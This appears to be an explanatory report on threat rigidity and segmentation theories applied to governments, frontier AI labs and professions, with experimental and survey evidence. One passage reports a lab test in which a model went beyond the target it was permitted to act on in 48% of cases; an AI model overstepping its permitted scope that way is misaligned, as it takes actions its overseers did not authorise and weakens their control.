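# Threat rigidity and fragmented responses in institutions facing rapid AI change

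## What are threat rigidity and segmentation?

Threat rigidity is the theory that people who expect serious harm to their organisation tend to consult fewer sources of information, let fewer people make decisions and repeat what they already know how to do. Segmentation is the idea that organisations that depend on one another may stop acting together when their surroundings change very fast, and each may look after its own interests. Both ideas come from organisational research and predate modern AI. They are relevant to AI because governments, AI companies and professions now have to respond to a technology whose abilities change within months.

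### Threat and rigidity

Researchers who use the theory mean something narrower by "threat" than people do in everyday speech. Amabile and Conti (1999), who studied a company while it was cutting staff, defined a threat as an external event or circumstance from which people expect harm to their vital interests. The people in charge must also feel that they have little control over what is coming. Suppose a family bakery learns that a supermarket with its own bread counter will open across the road. The opening is a threat because the owners expect to lose customers they need and have no say over it. A rise in the price of flour would not count as a threat if they could pass it on to their customers.

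Because the definition depends on what people expect, an event can count as a threat even if it later turns out to be harmless. A danger that nobody in the organisation has noticed does not count, however grave, so the theory does not cover it. A ministry that has done nothing about AI because its officials never thought about it is therefore not an example of threat rigidity.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that when an organisation is threatened, its people take in less information, through fewer channels, and influence moves to fewer people, usually nearer the top. Together these changes push the organisation towards its dominant response, the one it has practised most. In the bakery, the owner might stop asking staff and customers what they would like, take the daily ordering back from the shop manager, and bake more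 of the white loaf that has always sold best.

This is a poor plan against a supermarket that sells white bread for less, though it might be a perfectly good one for an ordinary slow January. Whether a rigid response is a mistake depends on how well the old routine fits the new problem. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009), a conference paper on emergencies, placed the danger in crises that are new or unusually large, where a well-practised response can make matters worse. AI is plainly new, but how well old routines fit it is less obvious and may differ from one institution to the next.

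The theory also describes change over time. If a firm's founder has always decided everything, control has not constricted when the founder also decides about AI. Identifying threat rigidity therefore requires knowing how the organisation worked before the threat, and that record is often missing. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of work on threat rigidity and criticised researchers for often neglecting the theory's assumptions and core arguments. They asked for clearer accounts of which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions, and for methods that can follow its effects over time. They list advancing technologies among the threats organisations now face, so applying the theory to AI is reasonable. But observers can easily attach the label to any institution they find slow or stubborn. To justify the label, a case needs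 evidence that decision makers saw a threat and that information, control and habits then changed in the way Staw and his co-authors described.

### Segmentation

The shopkeepers on the bakery's street have long paid into a traders' association, which runs a shared car park and bargains with the town council. Then the supermarket announces its opening, just as rents go up and customers start buying more online. The butcher signs a private deal to supply the supermarket. The café owners ask the council to turn half the car park into outdoor seating. The bookseller, who now ships most orders by post, stops paying dues. Each move makes sense for the person who makes it. After a year the association has no money and the car park has closed, which hurts all of them, including the butcher.

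Segmentation occurs when a group of organisations that still need one another divides into parts that pursue their own ends without effective coordination. Researchers call such a group a field. Disagreement or a division of labour within a field is not enough for segmentation. Hospitals and fire services, for example, do quite different jobs but still work together at the scene of an accident.

The driving force in the idea is a turbulent environment, one that changes through its own dynamics, so that no single organisation can predict the results of its actions. *Hyperturbulence and the Emergence of Type 5 Environments* (1984) is an influential account of the extreme case, in which complexity and change exceed the members' collective capacity to adapt. The members then partition their environment to protect the capacity they have. Some parts become "social enclaves", which are roughly shelters,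 and others become "social vortices", where the turmoil takes over. The paper treats partitioning as an adaptive response, so a divided field has not necessarily failed. Organisations inside a shelter may be better off, at least for a while, though those outside may be worse off as a result.

### Inside an organisation and between organisations

Threat rigidity, as it applies to institutions, happens inside an organisation, while segmentation happens between organisations. The two can occur together. In the street example, the baker takes over every decision in the shop in the same months that the traders' association falls apart. A government could likewise move all its AI decisions into the prime minister's office while its cooperation with other governments breaks down. An observer who looked only at the prime minister's office would correctly report tighter control, and one who looked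 only at the international meetings would correctly report that nobody was in control.

Either can also occur without the other. A regulator might centralise and still share everything it learns with its counterparts abroad. A dozen agencies might each experiment freely and listen widely, yet end up with rules that contradict one another's.

A national government looks like a single organisation from abroad, but from within it is a field of ministries, agencies and courts. A quarrel between two ministries is an internal matter on the first view and segmentation on the second, so a claim about either theory means little unless the level of analysis is clear.

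### What AI threatens in governments, labs and professions

The table covers three kinds of institution: governments and their regulators; frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models; and professions such as medicine, law and accountancy, which control their own training and standards. For each, it lists what AI threatens and what an observer would see if the theories were right. The last two columns contain predictions, not findings.

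| Institution | What AI threatens | Rigidity inside it | Segmentation around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and regulators | Authority and legitimacy | A leader's office takes over AI decisions, hears fewer outside experts and reaches for an existing law | Agencies or countries write clashing rules and stop sharing what they learn |
| Frontier labs | Market position and safety | A few executives decide on releases, hear less from safety staff and repeat the last training recipe | Labs drop joint safety work and keep incidents to themselves |
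| Professions | Expertise and income | A governing council decides without asking working members and falls back on its old exams and licences | Specialties, firms and associations adopt conflicting rules |

A government's authority is its ability to make rules that others follow. Fast change in AI can weaken that authority because the systems a rule was meant for may be out of date by the time it takes effect, and the people who best understand the new ones work for the companies the rule is supposed to bind. Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that a government has the right to rule, and it suffers if citizens conclude that their government cannot protect them. George et al. (2006) combined threat rigidity with prospect theory to explain how decision makers respond when something affects their organisation's legitimacy. In prospect theory, people weigh losses more heavily than gains and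 often take risks to avoid a sure loss. The two theories can therefore predict opposite responses. A minister who fears a loss may cling to the familiar policy, as threat rigidity predicts, or gamble on a bold one, as prospect theory predicts.

For a frontier lab, the obvious threat is a rival. ARC Prize's *Results* page, which tracks scores on a family of reasoning tests, lists new entries dated between 9 and 17 November 2026 for top models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Labs also compete on price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, noted that in most of the charts OpenAI published for its new GPT-6.2 models, Anthropic's best models reached similar top scores, but OpenAI's reached any given level far more cheaply. Mowshowitz also pointed out that OpenAI chose those charts, but a competitor's executives would still have to take them seriously.

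The other threat to a lab comes from its own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to act on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The evidence on the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is mixed. Mowshowitz judged that it "seems pretty misaligned", meaning that its behaviour departs from what its users and makers intend, but the same article reported an outside test on which it scored four times as high for alignment as the previous best model. A lab's leaders have to decide on a release using evidence like this, and a habit of listening to fewer people would be harmful at that point.

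Professionals can charge fees, and in many cases hold a legal monopoly over certain work, because they have expertise their clients lack, so a threat to that expertise soon becomes a threat to their income. The labs advertise their models as capable of professional work. OpenAI's demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra included filling in a US income tax form and formatting a legal document, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has the heading "A new standard for professional work". Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, wrote that $20 a month now buys a model that surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. These are sales claims, and they don't establish how much of a lawyer's or an accountant's work the models can take over. But the theory of threat rigidity starts from what people expect, so an accountant who believes the claims is under threat whether or not they are true.

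AI can help each of the three as well as threaten it. A model that worries a regulator may also help it read ten thousand public comments, and a faster model is a lab's main source of revenue. The theory of threat rigidity does not apply to decision makers who see AI only as an opportunity.

### How fast the change has been

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate the pace of AI change. The test is a set of original puzzle games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goal. A player has to explore, work out how each game operates and what counts as winning, and apply those lessons to harder levels. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, launched it on 25 March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the scores at launch as 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also put the leading systems below 1%. On 17 November,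 less than eight months later, the foundation's results page recorded 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

That final figure depends on the software through which the model plays. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, described two setups. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the "provider adapter", uses the company's own tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, scored at best 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came with the adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported its standard score as 70.3%, behind the 81.2% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

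When GPT-6 Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in July. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW objected that the higher figure came from the adapter and the lower one from the standard setup, and conceded that its own coverage had made the same mistake. On the standard setup, OpenAI's models went from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November, which is a smaller rise than the one to 99.9% but still a very large one for four months.

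Before the launch, the foundation's staff guessed that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more moves than a person. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. If the people who design the tests can be this wrong about the next six months, a legislator or a medical council can hardly rely on a firm forecast. This is roughly what researchers mean by a turbulent environment.

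AI products are not all improving at the same pace. On the foundation's results page, Grok 4.7 from Elon Musk's company xAI stood at about 10% in late September, weeks after OpenAI had nearly reached the maximum score, and a small model from the company Thinking Machines scored under 3% in November. An institution's picture of AI may depend a good deal on which products its staff use. A high score in puzzle games also does not show that a model can run a hospital. The foundation says that the games have fixed, closed-ended mechanics and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. It does not regard GPT-6 Astra as artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The example does show rapid progress, since top scores on the test rose from near zero to near the maximum in less than a budget year.

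### The question

Both theories are difficult to apply because institutions would be expected to struggle under these conditions anyway. Almost any awkward response to AI can look like threat rigidity, and almost any failure to cooperate can look like segmentation. Simpler explanations are that large institutions are slow even in good times, that they protect their own interests, and that they sometimes hold back because caution is wise. Some rival theories also predict nearly the opposite of rigidity. Under prospect theory, people facing a loss may take bold risks, and under the theory of failure-driven search, poor results make an organisation look for new solutions.

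The question is whether threat rigidity and segmentation predict institutions' responses to AI better than these other explanations do. Suppose a medical association forbids its members to use AI for diagnosis. Slowness, self-interest, caution or rigidity could each explain the ban, and we couldn't tell which from the ban alone. There would be stronger evidence of rigidity if the association had consulted fewer doctors than it did over earlier technologies and left the decision to a smaller committee, and if both changes began only after its leaders came to see AI as a danger to the profession. To test for segmentation, we would similarly compare how well the organisations in a field worked together before and after AI began to change quickly.

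## Why might a threat make an organisation rigid?

The 1981 paper by Staw and colleagues reviewed earlier research on individuals under stress, on cohesion and conformity in groups, and on organisations in crisis or facing cutbacks. Without presenting new data, they argued that threat narrows attention, concentrates influence and strengthens old habits in all three settings. The mechanism differs between a person, a group and an organisation, and under some conditions the theory predicts the opposite effects.

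### From threat to habit

In individuals, rigidity starts with anxiety. *Resilience mechanisms at work* summarises the argument that anxious people take in less of what is going on around them and behave in less varied, more habitual ways. The owner of the bakery that faces a new supermarket might check the supermarket's bread prices every morning and fail to notice that commuters have started asking for breakfast. Familiar behaviour also reduces uncertainty and helps people protect what they still have, even when it no longer suits the situation, according to *Navigating the Digital Storm*, a review of research on people who fear losing their jobs to technology.

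Groups become rigid through loyalty. When members believe that the danger comes from outside and that they can beat it, they draw together, support their leader and press one another to agree. They ignore alternatives to the favoured solution and play down objections, and they can easily mistake all this for good teamwork.

The psychologist Irving Janis had used the word "groupthink" for the poor decisions of close-knit groups. Staw and colleagues noticed that every case behind Janis's theory involved an external threat, so the threat, rather than the closeness, may have caused the poor decisions. They also cited an experiment in which greater cohesion did not worsen a group's decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction.

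An organisation can become rigid even if nobody in it is frightened. In a crisis, managers receive more messages but have no more time to read them. According to *threat rigidity hypothesi* (2008), a set of study notes on the 1981 paper, the overloaded organisation processes less information, communicates in simpler terms and relies on what its people already know. Authority moves to the centre and procedures become more formal. Managers also cut costs and look for efficiency, which tends to remove projects that don't yet pay. Alternatives to the old routine are often such projects.

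The parallel between the three levels is the weakest part of the argument. Much of the research on individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s, and Staw and colleagues conceded that the studies they combined used overlapping but not identical ideas of threat and control. In an organisation, "constriction of control" means that fewer people decide, but *Resilience mechanisms at work* applies the phrase to an individual whose range of behaviour has shrunk. So a finding about nervous volunteers in a laboratory lends only indirect support to a claim about a ministry, where the more likely cause of rigidity may be that staff receive more messages than they can handle.

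### When a threat loosens control

A threat unites a group only if its members blame something outside the group and expect to win. If they blame the group's own failings, or expect to lose, Staw and colleagues predicted falling cohesion, unstable leadership, open dissent and looser control. Suppose the bakery's customers were leaving because the bread had got worse. The staff would have little reason to unite behind the owner, and the shop manager might start arguing for a new recipe. *Top Management Team Intrapersonal Functional Diversity and Adaptive Firm Performance*, a study of senior managers during the Covid-19 pandemic, suggests a benefit in such cases, since a threat that comes from within, or that looks very hard to solve, may bring the top team new information.

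People who cite the theory often forget this half of it, consistent with DeBode and colleagues' complaint that researchers neglect its core assumptions. The omission matters for AI because a lab's leaders may see a rival's new model as an external threat they can meet, but bad behaviour by their own model as a failing of the lab. The theory could then predict tighter control in the first case and dissent in the second. It also implies that a professional association whose members think they have already lost to AI should split rather than unite.

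The extra conditions make the theory more realistic but easier to abuse. Someone who already knows the outcome can explain a tightening by saying the members expected to win, and a quarrel by saying they didn't. To test the theory properly, a researcher has to find out whom the members blamed and how they rated their chances before looking at what they did.

Staw and colleagues also argued that rigidity makes an organisation more likely to survive incremental change but more likely to be destroyed by radical change. When change is incremental, the response that worked last time may be right, and an organisation that drops everything to repeat it will act quickly and with few resources. The old lessons no longer apply in radical change, so repeating the old response makes the threat worse.

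*Resilience mechanisms at work* uses "rigidity" only for habitual responses that don't work and calls the effective ones "sustainability". Under that definition, nobody can identify rigidity until the results are known. The older usage is more practical because an observer can record that a regulator consulted fewer people and applied a familiar rule before knowing whether the rule will work.

### Failure as a reason to search

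Richard Cyert and James March had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They argued that managers compare results with an aspiration level, the result they regard as satisfactory. When results fall short, managers look for a solution, and this search can lead them to options they would have ignored in a good year. If the bakery's owner hopes to earn 60,000 pounds but earns 40,000, the shortfall is a reason to ask the staff for ideas.

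The prediction that threats cause rigidity has limits. *Strengthening or Restricting?*, a study of companies' sustainability policies during the pandemic, notes that missed aspirations encourage firms to solve problems and learn, as long as the stress is not too extreme. It adds that firms with spare resources are better placed to make such changes. An owner who can't pay the next flour bill, for example, would find it hard to experiment.

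Failure-driven search also differs from threat rigidity in how people settle disagreements. In Cyert and March's theory, they seek a course of action that enough of them can accept, whereas under threat rigidity the dominant members impose one. De Schryver, in *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories*, recommends looking for traces of such differences, because researchers can hardly observe restricted information or hidden conflict directly. They can observe what people did and said, and whether a decision came from bargaining or an order.

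### Prospect theory and the sure loss

Research on how individuals choose between gambles poses a different challenge. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) criticised expected utility theory, the standard economic model, as a description of how people decide under risk. In their alternative, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often their current position. Losses weigh more than gains, but people gamble to escape a loss for a different reason: each further pound lost hurts a little less than the one before.

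Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the theory. They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford and asked each of them, over three one-hour sessions, to choose between gambles and certain amounts of money. The median answers fitted a formula in which the value of losing an amount x is

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

The 2.25 means that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. Because the exponent of 0.88 is below 1, each additional unit of loss counts for less than the one before.

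Suppose somebody must either lose 50 for certain or accept an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. The average loss is 50 either way. Leaving aside the way people distort probabilities, the formula gives these values:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 50 for certain | −2.25 × 50^0.88 | about −70.4 |
| Even chance of losing 100 or nothing | 0.5 × (−2.25 × 100^0.88) | about −64.7 |

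The gamble has the less negative value, so this person takes it. The 2.25 multiplies both values and does not affect the choice. Losing 100 feels only about 1.84 times as bad as losing 50, so a 50% chance of losing 100 feels less bad than a sure loss of 50. This matches the students' answers. At the median, they judged the gamble to be as bad as a sure loss of 42, and therefore better than a sure loss of 50.

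The result depends on what the person counts as a loss. Suppose the bakery owner has already accepted the loss of 50 and measures gains and losses from there. Carrying on as before is then worth zero, and the gamble is an even chance of gaining 50 or losing another 50. Its value is about −19.5, so the owner refuses it. The 2.25 matters here because the choice now mixes a gain with a loss. When the students faced an even chance of losing 100, they wanted a possible gain of about 202. The theory therefore predicts that someone still trying to get back to last year's position will take risks that someone who has accepted the loss would refuse.

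Prospect theory also predicts caution towards unlikely disasters. The students treated a 5% chance of losing 100 as equal to a sure loss of 8, although the average loss is 5. Across the experiment, 87% of choices favoured risk when the probability of a loss was at least 50%, and 80% avoided risk when it was 10% or less. A minister who regards an AI catastrophe as possible but improbable might therefore spend a lot to prevent it, and prospect theory could explain that without threat rigidity.

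The participants were students choosing among stated odds, and they received a flat 25 dollars whatever their answers. Tversky and Kahneman argued that real stakes rarely change the main patterns. De Schryver questions the setting, because managers are seldom forced to choose on the spot. They can wait, learn more and spend months persuading colleagues before they commit any money. People also behave differently when they learn about risks from experience than when they read the odds on a screen.

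### What each theory predicts for an untried strategy

Suppose the gamble is now a plan to turn half the bakery into a breakfast café. If the shop keeps baking as before, it will lose 50,000 pounds this year. The café would either erase that loss or double it, with equal odds.

Under prospect theory, the owner opens the café if last year's income is still the reference point. Under failure-driven search, the outcome is less definite. The owner looks for ideas because of the shortfall, and these may include the café or a contract to supply the local school, but the people involved still have to agree on one. Under threat rigidity, the shop bakes more white bread, and the owner may never make the comparison, because the café was the shop manager's idea and the owner no longer asks the manager for ideas.

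That contrast holds only because the familiar option is the safe one. Suppose instead that the owner could sell the lease at a certain loss of 50,000, while a price war over white bread carried an even chance of losing everything or nothing. Prospect theory and threat rigidity would then both predict that the owner will make more white bread. Similarly, a frontier lab that answers a rival with a bigger and more expensive version of its usual training run is both repeating a well-learned response and taking a large risk, so the decision alone is not enough to tell which theory explains it.

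### Attempts to reconcile the theories

The example assumes even odds for simplicity, but nobody knows the odds of an untried strategy. William Ocasio used this point to reconcile prospect theory with threat rigidity, first in a working paper, *The structuring of organizational attention and the enactment of economic adversity*, and then in a 1995 article. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report his distinction in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*. Prospect theory deals with options that are risky but well specified, and threat rigidity with options whose odds are unknown. People may therefore gamble when they know the odds but fall back on habit when they don't. If that is right, threat rigidity should be the better guide to institutions that face AI, because hardly anyone can give them reliable odds.

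James March and Zur Shapira proposed that managers have two reference points, the aspiration level and the point at which the organisation fails, and that they attend to one at a time. Say the bakery's owner wants to earn 60,000 pounds and will have to close if earnings reach zero. At 50,000 the target is close, and the owner takes some risk to reach it. At 10,000 the owner thinks mostly about closure and avoids anything that might cause it. The same firm could therefore show failure-driven search when it is far from ruin and rigidity when it is close. Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, similarly treats risk-taking as dependent on which point the decision maker is focused on at the time and how the available resources compare with it.

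De Schryver added a second decision maker. Suppose the owner has a sister who shares the business and is content with 45,000. When the shop earns 50,000, the owner is below the 60,000 target and wants to try something new, while the sister is above hers and sees no need. They may put off the decision, and waiting will settle it only if earnings rise above 60,000 or fall below 45,000. The bakery looks rigid to an outsider because the two disagree about whether there is a problem, even though neither has stopped listening or seized control.

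Katsuhiko Shimizu proposed that small losses set off search and large ones set off rigidity, and data on when US companies sold off parts of their business gave this some preliminary support. De Schryver objects that this changes the theories to avoid a conflict between them. Staw and colleagues meant their argument to cover anything that feels threatening, not just a threat to survival, and a strong company that misses an ambitious target can feel threatened too. The objection is fair as a reading of the 1981 paper, but a theory can be right over a narrower range than its inventors hoped, and the warning about extreme stress in *Strengthening or Restricting?* fits Shimizu's account.

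Sarkar and Osiyevskyy reviewed the conflict as a paradox in *Organizational change and rigidity during crisis* (2017), and their keywords list decision-making and decision implementation separately. The distinction matters because an organisation can make a bold decision and then carry it out rigidly. The bakery's owner might decide on the café, as prospect theory predicts, and then run it with the old opening hours and the old menu. Someone who read only the minutes of the meeting would see a bold response and miss the unchanged routines.

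### When the threat is to legitimacy

Governments and professions often worry more about legitimacy than about profit. George and colleagues argue that their response to a threat to legitimacy depends on what else decision makers expect to lose with it. Those who expect to lose resources such as money depart from the accepted practices of their field, as prospect theory predicts, while those who expect to lose control over their own choices conform, as threat rigidity predicts.

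In one of their examples, the state of Wisconsin was contributing a shrinking share of its university system's money, and people had begun to question how the system drew up its budget. The university started using written narratives to argue for funds, a clear break with earlier practice. In another example, by contrast, pharmacists whose professional autonomy was challenged displayed the behaviour their profession approved of.

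Managers seem to distinguish threats to resources from threats to control, though not completely. In the studies that George and colleagues cite, managers rated how much an event concerned resources and how much it concerned control. The two ratings had a correlation of between 0.50 and 0.56, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. March and Shapira interviewed managers who thought that missing a target justified taking risks. These managers were more willing to take risks when they had enough assets to feel in control of the company's future, and they likened taking risks without that control to gambling.

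When decision makers can't tell which kind of loss they face, George and colleagues expect them to take two separate actions at once. They would make a substantive change to how the organisation works to address the threat from whoever has more power over it, and take a mostly symbolic action to address the threat from whoever has less.

Suppose a law society fears that the government will take away its right to license lawyers and that small firms, annoyed by its silence on AI, will stop paying their dues. The government is the stronger party and threatens the society's control, so the society keeps its actual licensing rules in line with those of other professions. For the small firms, it names and launches a bold AI programme but gives it no staff. If the firms were the stronger party, the prediction would be that the society makes real changes to its rules and offers the government a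 reassuring code of conduct.

James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied companies whose boards wanted to buy back shares and whose chief executives did not. The companies formally adopted buyback programmes but failed to carry them out, more often where the chief executive had more power over the board. The finding supports the idea that power shapes which promises an organisation keeps. It does not show that the executives were confused about what threatened them, an idea that George and colleagues added.

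Another weakness of their theory is that it is based on older studies that they reinterpreted, so it explains results that were already known. They also treat conformity to the field as equivalent to an organisation's own well-learned response, but an organisation can conform by doing something new to it. One of their examples of a response to lost control is East European firms that copied Western ways of organising after the planned economies collapsed. Copying successful firms abroad may well have been the safe choice, but it was a great change for the firms themselves. Similarly, a regulator that hurriedly adopted another country's AI law would be conforming without falling back on any habit of its own.

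George and colleagues also left out organisations that do nothing. They reasoned that inaction counts as a gamble when an organisation faces a threat but not when it faces an opportunity, and that it may simply reflect inertia. This kept their model simple, but it means the model has no prediction for a ministry or medical council that has seen the threat from AI, discussed it and issued no rule.

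## What do experiments and surveys show about behaviour under threat?

Other researchers have tested the 1981 argument. Laboratory experiments have mostly used small groups to test its claims about information and control. Researchers who study companies have mostly examined whether firms in trouble try fewer new things, which is the last step in the argument.

### Small groups in the laboratory

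Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly ran one of the first direct tests of threat rigidity in 1985, with groups that managed imaginary companies in a business game called Tycoon. Later researchers usually describe the result as partial support for the theory, because groups under threat used less information but did not concentrate control in fewer members. In 1989 Linda Argote, Marlene Turner and Mark Fichman reported that threat did centralise control in groups doing a laboratory task. Kamphuis (2010), in *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?*, a talk to military researchers, cited the 1985 study as evidence that threat narrows groups' use of information and the 1989 study as evidence that it tightens control.

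Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the claim that stress concentrates authority. They reasoned that if it does, juniors should defer more to their leader and the leader should listen less to juniors. They recruited 78 male students at a US Navy technical school and introduced each one to a partner over what appeared to be closed-circuit television but was actually a videotape. Some students met a Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and others met a Seaman Webster, whom they outranked.

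Each student then looked at 25 slides and judged which of the two chequerboard patterns on each contained more white. He made a first choice, saw his partner's choice and made a final one. The slides had no right answer, and the experimenters made the partner disagree most of the time so that they could count how often each student stuck to his own view.

Driskell and Salas created stress by telling some of the students that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room during the task. They fitted the room with warning signs and exhaust vents but never released any gas. They also told these students that only their own final answers would count as the team's score. The table gives the share of disagreements in which students kept their first choice.

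| Student's position | No stress | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Junior to the partner | 57% | 41% |
| Senior to the partner | 73% | 60% |

Juniors deferred more than seniors, as one would expect in a navy, but stress made both ranks defer more, by a similar amount. The seniors became better listeners under stress, contrary to the centralisation argument.

It is less clear that the threat caused this. The stressed students faced both the gas and sole responsibility for the score, and the responsibility alone could have made them keener to take advice. Driskell and Salas made a similar suggestion, that people under stress may want to share the blame. They also pointed out that a student's partner was his only source of information about the task. The head of a large organisation has many sources and can ignore all but a few trusted subordinates. Their result is therefore evidence against centralisation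 in pairs, but it does not show whether a ministry would centralise under threat.

The behaviour of the juniors fits earlier research better. Driskell and Salas describe a study of simulated flights in which captains pretended to become partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer failed to take over. So control can become concentrated at the top because people lower down stop speaking or acting, even if the leader would welcome their help. Someone who checked only whether the leader had become more domineering would miss this.

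Kamphuis considered tasks like the chequerboards too simple, because team members hardly need one another. Kamphuis reported an experiment in which teams of three civilians planned how to evacuate a group of people from hostile territory. One member handled intelligence, another handled logistics, and the third led the team. Messages about rebels, snow and broken vehicles reached different members, who had to pass them on to whoever needed them.

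Half of the 26 teams believed they were taking part in a study of performance at high altitude. They expected the oxygen in a climatic chamber to fall, although it stayed normal, and a physician had told them that they might get headaches, vomit or faint.

The threatened teams opened fewer of the messages that contained relevant but hidden information, and their members reported a poorer overview of the situation. Their leaders exerted more control and invited less participation. Members discussed the plan less by email, sent less information to the right person and made more errors. The difference in errors was about two standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind, and the other differences ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations.

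Three of the eight differences, including the one in opened messages, are statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that any effect will be in the predicted direction. With 13 teams in each group, the evidence for any single measure is weak, though all eight differences are in the same direction. The evidence is stronger because the software logged which messages people opened and forwarded, so the findings do not rely only on self-reports.

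The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. A person can pay more attention to the colleague in front of them while ignoring half of their inbox. The leaders in Kamphuis's study also had a defined job and a complicated plan to organise, which gave them something to take control of. Kamphuis added that threat does not harm actions that only follow rules, so a simple task may be a poor test of rigidity.

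In a follow-up with 174 Dutch officer cadets in 58 teams, some teams first had training that made members aware of who knew what and how they depended on one another. Threat harmed coordination and the monitoring of one another's performance only in the teams without that training.

### Threat, loyalty and stubbornness

Staw and colleagues suspected that external threat, rather than cohesion, explained the poor decisions that Janis had called groupthink. Marlene Turner, Pratkanis, Probasco and Leve varied both factors, using group labels to make some groups more cohesive and threatening members' self-esteem. In two experiments, the combination of cohesion and threat produced poor decisions. Each factor also affected some of the groupthink symptoms that members reported, but the researchers found no extra effect on symptoms from combining them.

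*Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* reports a similar pattern from a simulated dispute over values and scarce resources. Large increases in perceived threat went with worse problem solving whether cohesion stayed the same or rose. Groups with high and rising cohesion got worse at problem solving regardless of how much the threat grew. Staw and colleagues seem to have been right that threat does harm on its own, but cohesion does some harm too.

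Feeling threatened also differs from being under pressure. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental for group decision-making* distinguishes people who experience a demanding situation as a challenge from those who experience it as a threat. Across three studies of groups whose members disagreed about a task, threatened members held more rigidly to their first opinions and processed information with more bias. This matters when applying the theory, because two committees with the same workload and bad news may differ in whether their members feel able to cope.

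### Companies in trouble

Researchers can't randomly assign companies to face serious threats, so those who study whole organisations usually have to rely on threats that occur without their intervention. In *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001) compared the explanation that threats and opportunities lead directly to different actions with the explanation that the effect also depends on the organisation's characteristics. They treated loss of control and loss of resources separately, as George and colleagues later did.

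Threats had the effects that the literature predicted, both directly and in combination with the organisation's characteristics, but opportunities did not. This supports the idea that rigidity and risk-taking are responses to different kinds of loss. It does little to weaken threat rigidity theory, which, as George and colleagues note, never explicitly dealt with opportunities. It is harder to reconcile with the expectation that gains would simply reverse the effect of losses. George and colleagues based their own account of legitimacy partly on this study, but that is not independent confirmation, because Chattopadhyay co-wrote both.

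Unlike most researchers, Amabile and Conti had already surveyed their company, an American electronics firm with more than 30,000 employees, before its trouble began. In 1993, about four months after the first survey, the chairman announced cuts of 12 to 15% of the workforce. Amabile and Conti surveyed new random samples of staff when the cuts were about 60% complete, when they officially ended, and five months after that. In all, 754 people answered. The figures below are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 4.

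| What staff rated | Before | During | Official end | Five months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 2.73 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Productivity | 2.91 | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.87 |
| Freedom in their work | 2.93 | 2.76 | 2.80 | 2.97 |
| Encouragement from the organisation | 2.58 | 2.24 | 2.35 | 2.47 |
| Organisational obstacles to creativity | 2.25 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 2.18 |

Productivity nearly recovered, but creativity remained well below its starting point. The company's records partly supported the staff's impressions. Between the year the cuts began and the year they ended, the number of employees fell by 15%, while the number of invention disclosures, the forms on which staff report new ideas, fell by 24%, or roughly a tenth fewer per person. However, the records covered only two years, and the most inventive people may have been the ones who left.

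Staff who expected further cuts in their department reported less creativity, lower morale and more desire to leave, while the size of past cuts predicted these outcomes much less well. This fits the definition of a threat as expected harm. But the three measures of downsizing together explained only about 4% of the variation in creativity ratings.

Amabile and Conti used threat rigidity to explain why the working environment might deteriorate, but they did not test the theory. They left to future research its specific predictions that centralised control would make staff feel less free and restricted information would make them feel less encouraged. Their measures of freedom and encouragement both fell, as predicted. But an engineer may feel less free because a colleague has left and the workload has doubled, even if the same people still make the decisions. Amabile and Conti warned that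 their study covered only one company and identified relationships, not causes.

Studies of much larger samples show a similar pattern in less detail. In *Entrepreneurial orientation and environmental hostility*, Kreiser and colleagues (2020) analysed 60,440 observations of 6,481 firms between 1998 and 2017. They found that firms in more hostile environments generally allocated their capital less entrepreneurially. They had predicted that rising hostility would at first make firms more entrepreneurial, because some would see openings, and that firms would pull back sharply once the costs outweighed the benefits.

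A bakery that stops buying new ovens when the supermarket opens would fit this pattern, but its owner might be rigid or might simply have no money. Kreiser and colleagues partly addressed this problem by considering slack, meaning spare resources that a firm can recover from its existing costs. They argued that slack cushions a firm's behaviour against changes in hostility. However, a hostile market doesn't necessarily mean a frightened management team, and researchers can't tell from spending figures whose advice the directors stopped hearing.

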